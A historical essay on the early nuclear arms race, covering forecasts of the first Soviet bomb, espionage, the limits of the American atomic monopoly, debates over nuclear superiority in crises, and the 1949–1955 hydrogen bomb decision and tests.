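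Even the good American intelligence of 1949 pointed to a late date for the first Soviet bomb. A State Department note on that July's joint estimate cited "definite proof" of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water. Reactors using heavy water alone could not have produced enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. American intelligence had not picked up even a rumour that the Soviets were making reactor-grade graphite, the alternative to heavy water. But Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

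Steury also suspects that the analysts weren't paying enough attention. Their office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

### How much time the spies saved

The most valuable Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. He gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans dropped on Nagasaki, and the Soviets copied its design for their first test. He also told them about plutonium's tendency to fission spontaneously, which they could not measure because they had none. Theodore Hall, a younger Los Alamos physicist, provided material that helped confirm what Fuchs had sent.

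Historians estimate that espionage saved the Soviets about one to three years. The US Department of Energy's historians give a figure of "at least 12-18 months" in OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), and Burr says a year or two. History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* gives two years as a conservative figure for Fuchs's information alone. Holloway's book implies two to three years, since, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), he thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information.

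The lower half of this range seems more likely. Uranium shortages delayed the project, and a fault closed the first plutonium production reactor for a year. An early bomb design was not much use without the fissile material to build it. But the spies also told Kurchatov which methods had worked, which spared him some dead ends.

Espionage cannot explain why the worst forecasts were so far off. Without it, the Soviets would probably have tested a bomb around 1951, about when Szilárd, Bethe and Seitz expected. Even a three-year delay would have put the test in 1952, before the CIA's most probable date and long before the date Groves gave the Senate.

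### Why the lead was so hard to predict

Any forecast of how long the American monopoly would last depended partly on how hard the Soviet Union would try to end it. In early 1945 the Soviet project had perhaps 1,000 people, and that May its leaders asked for only another 400 for Kurchatov's laboratory. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, had suspected that the spies' reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the work into a crash programme. By using the bomb, the Americans had shown the Soviets that it worked and that they needed one, which probably shortened the American lead.

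Good intelligence would have improved the forecasts, but only up to a point. Kurchatov, who knew the Soviet project better than any American could, originally planned to have a bomb in 1947 and missed by about two years. Szilárd's forecast, made in the United States, was off by about as much.

The Soviet test ended the monopoly, but it did not immediately give Stalin a force that could retaliate. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The CIA's date was therefore a poor forecast of the first Soviet bomb, though it happened to be fairly accurate for the first Soviet arsenal.

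## What the atomic monopoly and later nuclear superiority achieved

For four years the United States could have dropped atomic bombs on the Soviet Union without being hit by any in return. The Soviet Union still kept its hold on eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for controlling atomic energy and, in June 1948, blockaded the western half of Berlin. The monopoly did not give the United States decisive advantage, even though conditions were as favorable as a weapons monopoly could be expected to offer. This was partly because the American force was small and hard to use.

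### The force

The political scientist Paul Avey gives these figures for the American stockpile in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Warheads | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The stockpile more than tripled in 1949, but the monopoly ended that year. Few people in the government or the armed forces knew how many bombs there were.

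Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry atomic bombs. All were B-29 bombers from one group at Roswell, New Mexico, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. By mid-1948 the assembly teams together could finish two a day, so preparing 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. Longer-range B-36 bombers began to arrive that June, but there were few of them and their crews had little experience. The Air Force also lacked escort fighters and detailed information about its targets.

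General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, in late 1948 and ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target. In 303 bombing runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet (about three kilometres) from their targets. A Hiroshima-type bomb would not have destroyed a target at that distance.

The Soviet Union was far stronger on the ground. It had an estimated 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. In March 1949 the British counted only ten Western divisions available to meet an attack. American planners expected the Red Army to overrun most of continental Europe, in six months by one estimate and two by another. American troops would retreat to Britain and the Suez area, the Air Force would bomb Soviet industry with atomic weapons, and the United States would then raise an army to retake the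 Continent. Avey compares the plan to a replay of the Second World War, with atomic bombs replacing the great bomber fleets.

### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what this bombing would do to the Soviet war effort and the Soviet people's will to fight. The Chiefs gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The officers answered on 12 May 1949, three and a half months before the first Soviet test, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949).

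The committee examined the opening phase of the current war plan, code-named Trojan, in which Strategic Air Command would attack 70 urban areas in about 30 days. It assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, because the Chiefs had ordered a separate study of whether the bombers could get through. After LeMay's exercise, this was a very generous assumption. The committee's figures are therefore an upper limit on what the plan could have achieved, at least if the intelligence about Soviet industry was sound.

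The officers expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The loss would be temporary, and how long it lasted would depend on how fast the Soviets rebuilt and how hard the Americans kept bombing. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would quickly run short. As many as 2.7 million people would die, and there would be another 4 million casualties, depending on Soviet civil defence. That death toll would have been about a tenth of the Soviet Union's in the Second World War, which it had won.

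Harmon and his colleagues concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate or critically weaken its leaders' control. They expected most Soviet citizens to take the bombing as proof that their government had been right about foreign enemies, and to become more willing to fight. A minority might hope for liberation, but could do little unless Allied forces arrived quickly. The bombing also would not seriously hinder the first Soviet advances into western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Soviet armies would begin to lose mobility only as they used up their stocks of fuel and equipment, and the committee could not say when, because nobody had reliable figures for those stocks.

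In a draft memorandum to the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs broadly accepted these conclusions, with reservations. They expected much heavier damage to targeted industries such as oil, and thought that so much destruction in so short a time would slow recovery. They described the findings about morale as informed opinion on a question nobody could answer firmly. The committee had warned that using the bomb would lead the Soviets to use every weapon of mass destruction they had, but the Chiefs replied that the Soviets would do so anyway if it suited them. They promised to revise the conclusions once they knew what share of the bombs was likely to reach their targets.

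Both the committee and the Chiefs thought the bomb was useful. Harmon's committee called it the only way to do rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war economy, and expected its early use to save many Allied lives. The members recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. They thought the bomb would help the United States win a long war but could not win one on its own.

### The Berlin blockade

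The Soviet Union's most direct challenge to the American atomic force came over Berlin. The city lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, but American, British and French troops held its western sectors. In June 1948 the three Western powers agreed to create a West German state and announced a new currency for their zones. Stalin feared that a revived western Germany would join a bloc against him. Soviet forces stopped road traffic to the city on 19 June and cut the railways and waterways on 24 June.

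Avey found the timing puzzling, since the Soviet leaders could have waited until they had a bomb of their own. He argues that they thought they would lose Germany if they waited. Molotov said on the eve of the blockade that losing in Germany would mean having lost the last war. The American monopoly did not stop the Soviet leaders from acting on an issue that mattered this much.

But the Soviets acted with great care during the Berlin blockade. They had tested Western reactions in the spring of 1948 by holding up trains, and they chose a place where the Americans would have to fire the first shot. They made no preparations for a wider war. When the Americans and British began supplying the city by air, Soviet officers did not jam their radar and kept working with Western officials at the centre that managed the air routes. The Soviets also let food and coal reach the western sectors from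 the Soviet zone. In October 1948 American intelligence judged that this trade still met most of the western sectors' needs. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949 without having stopped the creation of West Germany.

Avey attributes some of this caution to the bomb. Stalin told his scientists after Hiroshima that "the balance has been broken", and said in 1950 that even a few atomic bombs could destroy Moscow. Six days after the blockade began, the Soviet leadership approved new anti-aircraft forces, mainly to protect Moscow. Soviet intelligence had also learned that American war plans involved atomic weapons. The small size of the American stockpile offered only limited reassurance, because the Soviets could not stop American factories from making more bombs.

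Avey admits he has no direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the risk of an American atomic attack when they made their decisions about Berlin. He infers their reasons from what they said at other times and from how they behaved. The Soviets had other reasons for caution, including America's enormous capacity to mobilise and their own losses in the Second World War. The United States made its one attempt at a nuclear signal in July 1948, when it sent B-29s to Britain, but this had no visible effect. The planes could not carry atomic bombs, and the Soviets probably knew it.

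The American atomic monopoly probably helped deter the Soviet Union from turning the Berlin blockade into a war. There is much less reason to credit it with ending the blockade, which failed because the airlift worked.

### The Baruch Plan and the calls for preventive war

The United States also tried to bargain with its monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect all countries for secret work. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

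The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first and controls afterwards. Each proposal put most of the risk on the other side. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their territory to inspectors and stop their own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because it needed Soviet agreement.

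Stalin had ordered his own crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so American terms of any kind probably would not have satisfied him. The monopoly may also have made his diplomats harder to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, Molotov took a tough line to show that the bomb did not frighten him. Avey quotes Holloway's judgement that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

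A few people drew the harsher conclusion that if the monopoly was temporary and could not secure an agreement, the United States should use it while it lasted. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. Groves wrote in January 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally before they became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, with the threat of war if necessary. In 1948 he said that if war had to come, it would be better to fight before the Soviets had the bomb. Some people still favored preventive war after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in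 a week.

President Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September, calling it a weapon of dictators. He disliked the bomb and kept it in civilian custody. In 1948 he told Forrestal that he prayed he would never have to order its use again, but that he would if he had to. The objections to preventive war were practical as well as moral. In April 1950 NSC 68, a major review of American strategy, concluded much the same as Harmon's committee had. It judged that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia, including the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

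Before the Soviet test, there had seemed to be little urgency either. Few senior officials thought the Soviets would start a war on purpose, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet bomb until about 1953.

Timing also weakened the case for preventive war. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, when the Soviet Union was years away from building one, and did not have hundreds until after the first Soviet test.

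### Do states with more nuclear weapons win crises?

The United States lost its monopoly in 1949, but for many years it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Political scientists still disagree about whether such a lead helps a state get its way. In January 2013, one journal published two statistical studies that seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) starts from the idea that a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks, in which each side lets the danger of war rise until one backs down. Suppose a leader thinks a nuclear war would do 100 times as much harm as winning a dispute would do good. That leader should accept up to about a 1 per cent risk of war. If a larger arsenal halved the expected harm, for example by destroying more of the enemy's missiles before launch, the acceptable risk would double to 2 per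 cent. The state with superiority can therefore hold out longer.

Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which gave him 52 pairings of a state with an opponent. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponent were more likely to achieve their goals, even after he accounted for conventional military strength. They succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for states with fewer nuclear weapons (Kroenig 2013, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*).

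Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied only compellence, using more than 200 demands for change that states had backed with a threat of force between 1918 and 2001. They found that nuclear-armed states got their way about 20 per cent of the time and other states more than 30 per cent. They argued that the bomb should be of little help because it is a poor tool for seizing what is in dispute, and because the harm to a state from carrying out the threat would outweigh the value of most demands. Pakistan, for example, could not take Kashmir by bombing it. It could threaten New Delhi instead, but India has reason to doubt that Pakistan would start a nuclear war over territory it has lived without for decades.

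Each side found serious faults in the other's work. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, complained that Kroenig had counted every confrontation twice, once as a win and once as a loss, which made 20 crises look like more evidence than they were. They also said he had ignored alliances. They regarded the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 as a Soviet victory over a better-armed United States, but Kroenig also paired the Soviet Union with Britain and France, whose arsenals were small, and so got four observations in favour of superiority from the same crisis. When Sechser and Fuhrmann combined the arsenals of allies, the effect of superiority disappeared. They also objected that some of the victories he counted involved no coercion. In 1964, for example, the United States flew Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages, the Soviet Union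 protested, and Kroenig counted this as an American win.

Kroenig replied that adding up allied arsenals makes no sense for a crisis like Suez in 1956, when the United States was working against Britain and France. His result also held when he removed the states that had a nuclear-armed protector. He said that counting each state separately is standard practice, since both sides in a crisis can fail.

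Kroenig objected mainly to Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, which he said implied that states are better at coercion when they are weaker, in conventional as well as nuclear arms. He found this impossible to believe. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the governments of weak states often have good reasons to defy a strong state, such as their reputation and their standing at home.

Kroenig is clearly right that the side with more nuclear weapons won more often than its opponent in his 20 crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann wrote that it won only 10, no better than a coin toss, but their own table shows that the side with fewer weapons won only two and that eight crises had no winner. The objection about alliances is harder to answer because, with so few cases, a handful of disputed codings can decide the result.

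The two findings can also both be true. Analysts at CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, pointed out that nuclear weapons might be poor tools of coercion in general but still matter when two nuclear powers confront each other and the danger of war is already high.

### The few times states made nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that only 12 per cent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's threats by nuclear-armed states, and 17 per cent of Kroenig's cases, involved a nuclear threat. They looked instead for every occasion since 1945 on which a state demanded a change from an adversary and backed the demand with a nuclear threat, whether in words or by moving or testing weapons. They found ten, and judged that the threat contributed to success in three.

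| Date | Threat by | Target | Demand | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
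| June 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Resume border talks | No |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Resume border talks | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Drop a request for US and Soviet troops | No |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism | No |

Britain and France left Suez in 1956, but almost all scholars attribute their withdrawal to American economic pressure. The 1948 Berlin crisis is left out because Downes and Glaser classify the American aim there as deterrence.

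All three successful threats came from the side with more nuclear weapons, but so did several that failed, including the Soviet threat of June 1969 and the American threats to North Vietnam and Egypt, two countries with no nuclear weapons. Superiority may have helped, but it was clearly not enough to make a threat succeed.

Downes and Glaser attribute the mixed record to what they call selection. Governments know roughly how strong their opponents are before a crisis begins, and those that are weak and care little about the issue avoid the quarrel or give way early. By the time anyone makes a nuclear threat, the remaining states are fairly evenly matched, because a state with weaker arms usually cares more about the outcome. The size of their arsenals is then a poor guide to who will win. The result depends on what each side does during the crisis to show how much it cares. However, a large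 nuclear advantage should matter when the target did not expect a nuclear threat. Japan in 1945, for example, could not have allowed for a bomb it did not know existed.

In the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union, Soviet nuclear superiority achieved nothing for months, until a convincing threat to use it brought China to negotiate. In March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island and killed about thirty soldiers, although the Soviet nuclear force was vastly larger than China's. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but Mao Zedong still refused to talk. In August Soviet diplomats began asking other governments, including the American one, how they would react to a strike on those sites. After the director of the CIA leaked this, Chinese leaders prepared to evacuate cities and told residents to dig shelters.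 In October they agreed to negotiate, but they conceded nothing in the talks.

One could object that the bomb's greatest successes left no trace because weaker states gave way before anyone threatened them. Downes and Glaser reply that large concessions of this kind would be easy to see and that they know of none. Their reply applies to compellence, but restraint of the kind Avey describes in Berlin is much harder to observe.

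### Two readings of the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles being set up in Cuba. President Kennedy demanded their removal, blockaded the island, prepared an invasion and raised the alert level of American nuclear forces twice. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

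Believers in nuclear superiority see the Cuban missile crisis as clear support for their view. The United States had many more weapons able to reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had to reach America, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Kroenig and his critics disagree even on whether Kennedy was compelling or deterring. Kroenig notes that Kennedy was trying to change the status quo if it means Cuba with the missiles, and to restore it if it means Cuba just before they arrived.

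Six of Kennedy's senior officials, including Rusk and McNamara, denied in *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982) that nuclear superiority had mattered. They credited the outcome to conventional forces, because the United States could blockade or invade an island close to its own coast and the Soviet Union could not defend it. They argued that nuclear war would have been a catastrophe for both sides however many weapons each had, and wrote that "no one of us ever reviewed the nuclear balance for comfort".

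The six men's testimony is valuable, but they gave it twenty years later, and some of them had a position to defend. Rusk recalled in *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas J. Schoenbaum* (1985) that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, led the drafting of the essay. Earlier in 1982, Bundy and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had publicly urged the United States to consider renouncing first use of nuclear weapons. The six could also speak with authority only about the American side. American conventional strength in the Caribbean does not explain why Khrushchev did not retaliate against West Berlin, where his own forces had the advantage. Fear of the larger American nuclear arsenal might explain it, but so might fear of any nuclear war.

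Downes and Glaser think the Cuban missile crisis involved both surprise and selection. Khrushchev had expected to install the missiles before anyone noticed, so he had not planned for a nuclear confrontation. By the morning of 25 October, before news of the second American alert reached Moscow, he had concluded that he could not keep them without a war. He believed that an invasion was coming and that the fighting would turn nuclear. When he learned of the alert, he asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba. When no attack followed, he also demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey.

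In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) accuse advocates of nuclear superiority of leaving out the concessions that the stronger side made. In their view, a state needs a secure second-strike capability, and anything beyond that only encourages its rivals to build more. They also doubt that anyone can draw general laws from a few crises whose outcomes depended on the personalities and mistakes of particular leaders.

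Some of Kennedy's advisers, including the defence official Paul Nitze, wanted harsher action against Cuba. According to *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, such action would have led Soviet forces to use nuclear weapons against the American troops there. Kennedy expected any attack on the island to end in a nuclear war. The United States would have done far more damage than it suffered, but its losses would still have been far greater than the missiles in Cuba justified, so Kennedy made a deal.

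## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American officials, and a few of them wanted to respond with a bomb up to a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The size of an atomic bomb is limited because the more uranium or plutonium it contains, the harder it is to stop a chain reaction from starting too soon. Deuterium does not have this problem, and it is cheap. Once a designer can ignite some of it, adding more makes a larger explosion, so the only limit on the yield is the weight that an aircraft or ship can carry.

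### The argument over a crash programme

In 1949 nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb, which its supporters called the Super. Its leading advocate was Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the idea since 1942. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five members, ran the American bomb programme. On 5 October one of the members, Lewis Strauss, proposed an effort as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. The commission asked its scientific advisers about the proposal, and they met on 29 and 30 October with Oppenheimer as chairman.

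None of the eight General Advisory Committee members present supported a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", although the committee thought that a concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing one within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The committee also wanted more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that "the extreme dangers to mankind inherent in the proposal wholly outweigh any military advantage". They argued that if the Soviets built a Super and used it, "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective". They also saw a decision not to build the weapon as a chance of "providing by example some limitations on the totality of war".

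The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to tie American restraint to a worldwide pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. In *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman*, chairman Lilienthal (1949) relayed a finding that using materials for hydrogen bombs instead of atomic bombs might add little to the area the United States could destroy by 1956.

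The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) said that Soviet possession of the hydrogen bomb "without such possession by the United States would be intolerable", and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) warned that renouncing it could lead to "unilateral possession by the Soviet Government". He guessed that development would take about two years and that a Soviet project might already be well advanced.

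Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, made the boldest claim of decisive advantage. He wrote in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman* that "if we let Russia get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain". He calculated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy. An attacker could use half a dozen Supers on the enemy's industrial areas, freeing hundreds of atomic bombs to hit the air bases from which the enemy would retaliate.

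McMahon also accused the scientists of contradicting themselves by calling the Super far worse than an atomic bomb while holding that atomic bombs were an adequate reply to it. But a weapon can be far more destructive without being much more useful if few targets are large enough for it. McMahon gave the areas of Moscow and Leningrad as about 120 and 110 square miles, and conceded that the Soviet Union had perhaps two or three cities of suitable size. He argued that a Super could also destroy fleets, armies and scattered airfields. American cities were larger and more crowded, so the United States had more to lose if both countries had the weapon.

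The two sides were mostly arguing about different questions. The supporters had a good case that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb and would not hold back out of principle. The committee asked whether a Soviet lead would matter, given the American stockpile. Truman based his decision on the first question. By McGeorge Bundy's account in The New York Review of Books, the Joint Chiefs' paper had persuaded him by 19 January 1950. On 31 January he met for seven minutes with his three advisers on the matter, Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said there was no choice. He announced that day, in the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), that work on the "so-called hydrogen or superbomb" would continue. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

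### How many atomic bombs would be decisive

The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* (1950) said that about 200 ordinary Soviet atomic bombs delivered on chosen targets "might prove decisive" in knocking the United States out of a war. It expected the Soviets to have 100 bombs during 1953 and 200 sometime between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. If 200 were enough, it said, the atomic bomb was "after all an absolute weapon".

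The forecast of the Soviet stockpile was good. Historians now estimate that the Soviets had roughly 120 bombs in 1953 and 200 in 1955. But the threshold was 200 bombs on target, and the armed services had estimated the damage without allowing for lost aircraft, bad aim or American defences. The main Soviet bomber of the early 1950s, a copy of the B-29, could reach most American targets only on a one-way flight. To meet the threshold in 1955, the Soviets would have had to land practically every bomb they owned on target. The United States had more than 2,000 bombs that year.

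The services also used "decisive" in a limited sense, to mean that an attack might leave the United States unable to wage an offensive war, which falls short of defeat. They expected 200 bombs to cause more than 10 million casualties and to cut American capacity for war production by up to 30 to 50 per cent. Harmon's committee had expected a similar industrial loss from an American attack on the Soviet Union, but no surrender. The intelligence branches of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force all dissented from the estimate and disagreed with one another. The CIA thought that Soviet leaders would attack only if they were virtually certain of achieving surprise and preventing retaliation.

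### The tests

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked. It had two stages, an atomic bomb and a separate mass of fusion fuel. Radiation from the bomb compresses the fuel before the fuel ignites. The second stage can be as large as the designer likes. The Soviet Union started with a different design, Andrei Sakharov's "Layer Cake", which surrounded an atomic bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel and used ordinary explosives to compress them. It had only one stage, and Soviet scientists failed to scale it up.

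| Date | Country | Test | Yield (megatons) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 | Two-stage, liquid fuel, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s | 0.4 | Layer Cake, built as a usable bomb |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 | Two-stage, solid fuel, adaptable for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | About 1.6 | Two-stage, dropped from an aircraft |

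Mike weighed more than 50 tons, and its crew had to keep its deuterium fuel extremely cold. Bravo instead used a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. The General Advisory Committee heard that a shot, evidently Bravo, had yielded 14 megatons instead of the expected 2 to 8 because its designers had misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave. Soviet scientists controlled the yield of RDS-37 better, roughly halving it by replacing some of the fuel with inert material to protect people living nearby.

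### Nine months or three years

The CIA's historians, quoted by the Wilson Center, wrote that the first Soviet thermonuclear test came "a scant nine months" after the American one. They were counting from Mike to RDS-6s. *Sakharov's H-bomb*, a 1990 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives a gap of three years because it counts from Mike to RDS-37.

For a claim about decisive advantage, three years is the more useful figure, because RDS-6s lacked what made the Super frightening, a yield that could be increased almost without limit. RDS-6s was less powerful than King, a 0.5-megaton atomic bomb with no fusion fuel that the United States had tested in November 1952. According to Advance's *On This Day*, only about 20 per cent of RDS-6s's yield came from fusion, but this is a weaker reason for excluding it, since Mike also got most of its energy from fission, in the uranium around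 its fuel.

Even that figure compares an American experiment with a Soviet bomb. Bravo and RDS-37, both two-stage designs that an aircraft could carry, were tested just under 21 months apart. One could even argue that the Soviet Union led, because it tested RDS-6s, a usable bomb that got some of its energy from fusion, seven months before Bravo. German Goncharov, a physicist who helped design RDS-37, comes close to this view. He judged in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that by 1955 the Soviet Union was level with the United States and in some respects ahead, partly because it was the first to drop a thermonuclear bomb from an aircraft.

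American officials feared that the race was closer than it was. An official letter from the early 1950s, in the collection of the State Department's Office of the Historian, argued that the United States could only assume that the Russians "may be as far along as we are". Soviet scientists did not discover the two-stage principle until the spring of 1954, three years after Teller and Ulam.

### What the United States gained

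It is hard to find a case from those three years in which the hydrogen bomb let the United States force the Soviet Union to do something. Downes and Glaser's list of nuclear threats used to force a change contains no American threat between 1945 and 1962. The lead may have made Soviet leaders more cautious, but the United States already had far more atomic bombs than they did, so any separate effect of the hydrogen bomb is practically impossible to detect.

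The military gain is easier to see. LeMay's crews had missed their practice targets by miles in 1948, and McMahon had pointed out that a hydrogen bomb could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target. Large yields later made up for the poor aim of early long-range missiles too. The Joint Chiefs also expected hydrogen bombs to destroy a larger area with the same amount of ore. These were good reasons to want the weapon eventually, but they do not show that the United States needed it before the Soviet Union had one.

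### York's alternative history

In 1975 the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* he assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and still tested their Layer Cake in August 1953. The United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs, so it would already have had the King bomb, which was at least as powerful as the Layer Cake.

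American instruments would have detected the fusion in the Soviet test, and the government would then have started a crash programme. If that programme had moved at the pace of the real one, the government would have tested Mike in about April 1956. York thought the test might have come as early as September 1955, because computers were much better by 1953 and American scientists would have learned about fusion from smaller experiments.

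In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their two-stage bomb in November 1955. The two countries would then have been within a few months of each other, and neither could have exploited so small a lead, because turning a prototype into a large force usually took several years. York thought the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, since they would not have learned from Mike that a much better design existed. He also saw a chance, well below even, that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev could agree to do without the weapon.

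York's weakest assumption is that Americans starting in 1953 would have found the two-stage design as quickly as Teller and Ulam did. Teller and Ulam found it while doing calculations for a test that was a response to the Soviet atomic bomb. But York's conclusion could still hold if the Americans had taken somewhat longer. If the United States had needed until 1958, the Soviets would have had a few hydrogen bombs for two or three years while facing thousands of American atomic bombs. To cause the catastrophe McMahon warned of, they would have had to destroy nearly all of those atomic bombs before the American bombers took off.

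### Would the Soviet Union have stopped?

Soviet records cast doubt on the committee's hope that others would follow an American example. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), traces Soviet interest in the weapon to 1945, and a theoretical group was working on it by June 1946. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the American ideas. That June the Soviet government ordered a formal study and set up the group in which Sakharov devised his Layer Cake design. All this happened before the Americans began their debate. According to *Sakharov's H-bomb*, Sakharov later dismissed Fermi and Rabi's idea of an agreement. Holloway, as summarised by Amok Dispatch, also doubts that Stalin would have matched American restraint.

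This objection is strong against the committee, but it does not refute York, who assumed that Soviet work would go on. It would weaken his case only if the Soviets would have moved just as fast without American tests to spur them, and on that point the evidence mostly favours him. The 1948 orders were for a feasibility study. Goncharov says Soviet leaders put off a decision to build a bomb until Truman's announcement. They took up the matter within four days of it and ordered development on 26 February 1950.

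American tests then helped Soviet scientists find the right design. They had begun looking for a two-stage bomb in 1952, before Mike, but in November 1953 the government committed them to a larger Layer Cake, which proved a dead end. News of Bravo convinced them that a far better method existed, and they discovered it within about two months. Fallout may have helped them more directly. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1990 that debris from Mike could have revealed that strong compression was the key to the design, although Soviet scientists later said they had bungled the analysis.

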